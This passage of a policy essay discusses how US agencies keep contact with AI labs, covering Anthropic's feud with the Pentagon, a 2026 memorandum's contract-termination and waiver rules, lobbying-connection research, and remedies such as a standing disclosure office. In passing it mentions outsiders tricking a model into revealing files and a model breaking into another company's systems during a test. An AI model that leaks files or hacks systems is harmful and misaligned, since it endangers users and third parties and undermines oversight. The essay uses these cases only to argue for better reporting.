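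About six weeks later, Anthropic and the White House were discussing how agencies could use Mythos. An administration official told Axios that there was progress with the White House but none with the Department of War, as the administration calls the Pentagon.

Contact survived partly because the ban was narrower than it sounded. Trump had told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but while the lawsuits continued, the company could do business with everyone except the Pentagon.

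The departments also wanted different things from Anthropic. The Energy Department and the Treasury help protect the power grid and the financial system, and Mythos could show them where companies and local governments were vulnerable to attack. Anthropic's limits on weapons and surveillance hardly affect that work. The same official told Axios that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use the company's models, and that people at the Energy Department worried about Chinese attacks on the grid and didn't care about the Pentagon's complaint.

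Anthropic also had a product that officials couldn't yet get elsewhere. Even some who considered its leaders "woke doomsters" thought its tools were the best available for national security. At the height of the feud, a defense official said the two sides were still talking only because "these guys are that good".

That advantage had faded by early May, when Axios judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had caught up with Mythos. Yet the White House was still working on guidance that would let agencies get around the Pentagon's label, and it briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on its early plans for vetting models. By then officials probably had a broader reason to stay in touch, since they could hardly design a review of the most capable models without one of the companies that make them. People at top AI companies, meanwhile, told Axios that the labs needed to work with the government to avoid harsher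 measures.

Contact even survived inside the Defense Department, where the NSA was using Mythos while the Pentagon's lawyers were fighting Anthropic in court.

The quarrel made Anthropic's warnings harder to believe. A second official accused the company of "fear tactics" over Mythos. Anthropic now had an extra motive to stress how dangerous the model was, because an agency worried about Mythos was more likely to want the company back. Officials could reasonably discount what it told them for that reason, even if it was all accurate.

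### The termination clause in memorandum 11

In June 2026 Trump made it a general policy to break with companies in this way. Section 3(b) of the White House memorandum covers agencies that run national security systems, including the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Their heads must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies in section 2. This includes the companies' work as subcontractors. An agency can end a contract for convenience, which normally means paying for work already done. It can also end one for default, which treats the company as at fault and can make it pay the extra cost of a replacement.

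Crowell & Moring reads the clause as directed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, and Breaking Defense sees Anthropic as the obvious target. Both are probably right about the intention. But the memorandum doesn't name Anthropic, and the most relevant policy in section 2 has a slightly different aim, which is to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

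A contract term against surveillance doesn't give a company the power to shut off its model, though training the model to refuse certain orders might come close to that. The memorandum doesn't specify how many incidents make a pattern, and its section 7 gives companies no right to enforce the memorandum in court.

The rule on changes could give officials some useful information. Suppose a lab discovers that outsiders can trick a model used by the Air Force into revealing files. If the fix counts as a material change, the lab has to tell the government and get approval before making it. Officials would learn about the flaw, but the model might stay vulnerable while they decided.

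Agency heads may set up a process for waivers of up to a year where they need a company for national security. The memorandum's examples include "test and evaluation arrangements" and "threat intelligence sharing". Its drafters evidently saw that a complete break with a company could stop the government from testing the models that worried it. The agency head must report each waiver in writing to the president's science and national security advisers within 30 days, and can't delegate this to a deputy.

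A waiver lets contact continue but makes it less stable. Previously, an NSA engineer and a lab could work together under a contract until someone ended it. Under a waiver, the work stops within a year unless the agency head acts again, and the memorandum doesn't specify whether a waiver can be renewed. The agency head must also sign an exception for a company that the president may have publicly attacked. Some will do that for a model as good as Mythos, but fewer will do it for a lab that mainly offers an honest account of its own failures.

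Much informal contact seems to fall outside the clause. CAISI's testing agreements are not contracts to supply national security systems, and an official can still phone a company after ending its contract. A week after Trump signed the memorandum, the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models off the market, and within days the company's engineers were in Washington talking to officials.

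### What a lost contact is worth

*Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) measures what lobbyists lose when a personal contact leaves office. It compares the revenue of lobbyists who once worked for a US senator with the same lobbyists' revenue after that senator left the Senate. Comparing them with other lobbyists could confuse the value of connections with ability, because well-connected people may simply be more able. When the senator leaves, a lobbyist still knows as much about tax law but can no longer offer clients access to that senator.

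The lobbyists' revenue fell by 24 percent. *The Power of K Street*, the economists' summary of this research, estimates the typical loss at $177,000 a year and reports that it lasted at least three years. The drop was larger for lobbyists connected to senior senators or members of powerful committees.

The lobbyists' revenue dropped sharply when the senator left. If weaker staff had worked for weaker senators and both careers were already in decline, it would have fallen gradually. According to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), the economists also found the drop in a small group of cases where the senator left unexpectedly, which makes it less likely that clients or lobbyists had been planning for the exit.

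The result has limits even for lobbying. An earlier version of the paper, also called *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, found similar losses for people connected to House members only if the member was senior or sat on an important committee. The data cover only registered lobbyists, but d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2023), in *Shadow Lobbyists*, found that firms also earned more after hiring former congressional officials who did not register. When a senator leaves office, the senator's staff usually have to find new jobs too. LegBranch's *Cashing In On Connections* argues that a lobbyist's most valuable asset is relationships with other congressional staff, so part of the 24 percent loss may come from losing the aides rather than the senator.

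The study measured what clients paid, which is a poor guide to what officials learned, so the one-quarter drop in revenue doesn't show how much influence a lab loses, or how much information an agency loses, when a contact leaves. The lobbyists kept about three-quarters of their revenue, so most of their business didn't depend on one senator. A lab that has dealt only with the White House is in a weaker position after an election, because a new president replaces nearly all the political staff, while 99 senators remain when one leaves.

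### Why spare contacts can fail together

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an official stays in the same job each year with probability 0.7 and the official's contact at a lab stays with probability 0.8. If the two are independent, both are still in place after one year with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and after two years with probability 0.56² ≈ 0.31.

A lab can protect itself by keeping up three such pairs. If they too are independent, the probability that at least one lasts two years is

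1 − (1 − 0.3136)³ ≈ 0.68

But if all three officials are political appointees, a new administration removes them at about the same time. The probability then falls to zero, as it would even with thirty pairs.

If there is a one-in-four chance that a new administration arrives during the two years, a lab with three pairs that all involve appointees has a probability of 0.75 × 0.68 ≈ 0.51 of keeping at least one. If one of the three officials is a career employee whose job doesn't depend on the election, the probability rises to about 0.59. With three career officials, it is back to 0.68.

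A probability of 0.7 is high for some of the most important posts. CAISI's first director stayed for a year, and the next two stayed for four days and three months. The White House job of coordinating AI policy also changed hands more than once in 2026. No election caused that year's changes. If the probability that the official stays each year is 0.4, the probability that a pair lasts two years is 0.10, and the probability that at least one of three pairs does is 0.28.

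Departures from Congress also come in waves. According to LegiStorm (2026), 866 members and staff left for lobbying jobs in 2025, the year after a presidential election. That was a record, and 60 percent more than in 2024. Some of them had presumably attended the labs' early briefings.

The example ignores replacements, and a new official can get to know a lab within weeks. But the newcomer won't know which of the lab's earlier claims turned out to be true, and a dangerous model may appear during the gap.

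### Ways to make contact last

Governments can make contact less dependent on particular people. The available remedies all have some cost in speed or candor.

| Remedy | What it can survive | Cost in speed | Cost in candor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career officials as contacts | Most elections | They often need approval before they can act | Small, unless political staff supervise them closely |
| Written agreements | Departures on both sides | Months of negotiation at the start | Employees may say only what the agreement covers |
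| Contracts | Departures, but often not a quarrel | Slow purchasing rules, then frequent contact | A supplier that wants a renewal may play down faults |
| A standing office for reports | Departures on both sides | One more step before the right agency hears | People are more guarded in writing than on the phone |
| A statute | A new president | Possibly years to pass or amend | Companies may report only the legal minimum |

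The easiest remedy is for labs to choose career officials as contacts, which they can do immediately, but those officials are less secure than they look. The plan to fire NIST's probationary staff would have hit career employees, and the White House can also change whom career officials work for. According to Reuters, a White House official justified moving three of CAISI's senior people by citing coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move may well speed up decisions, but a lab engineer who used to discuss a failed test freely with a CAISI official may say less once that official reports to the people who negotiate release dates.

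Written agreements have the best record so far, since the ones from 2024 survived a hostile change of government. They would be more useful if they named posts rather than people and specified which findings a lab should report during training. Either side can still withdraw, so an agreement serves mainly to remind both sides what they once found useful and to brief new officials when they start.

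A contract gives a lab's engineers a reason to be in government offices every week, where they may mention things that nobody would put in a formal report. But the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic began over a contract, and the administration first responded by canceling the company's contracts.

Federal contracts can also make labs less open with Congress. According to Crowell & Moring, on 20 November 2026 Trump ordered federal contractors to notify the White House and the contracting agency immediately when Congress asks about their communications with the executive branch. Contractors must withhold whatever the White House or the agency decides is privileged. If a House committee asks two labs what they told the NSA about a model, the one with federal contracts may have to withhold information that the other can give.

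In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues propose the most detailed version of a standing office. Congress would appoint a coordinator for labs' warnings, each kind of danger would have a lead agency, and developers and agencies would agree on common terms for describing what a model can do. A lab with a worrying result in biology would know where to send it even if everyone it used to call had left. The coordinator would set a minimum for sharing information and wouldn't replace other contacts, so an executive could still phone the White House in an emergency.

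Such an office could get too many reports, and an official with 900 to read might miss the one about water plants. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues warn that companies afraid of being punished for silence may report everything, as has happened with the American hotline for child abuse images. They argue that clearer definitions would help. Legal protection for companies that report in good faith would also make labs more candid, though the government would have to avoid excusing the negligence that caused a problem.

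Clayton's task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*), so it could recommend a standing office in early 2027. But if Trump created the office by executive order, his successor could close it just as easily.

A statute is the only one of these remedies that a president can't cancel alone, though an administration can still underfund an office it dislikes. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, ABC News reported. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. Congress could guarantee the center's funding and require it to keep enough technical staff to check a lab's claims.

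Congress could pass a law that sets up the office, pays for it and protects voluntary reports, without making every conversation compulsory. Engineers would still be free to call about a result they don't yet understand. This would discourage candor much less than a broad duty to report, but it would let labs decide whether to disclose their most embarrassing findings. For a short list of events, such as a model breaking into another company's systems during a test, Congress could require a report within a day or two and let the lab send the full explanation later.
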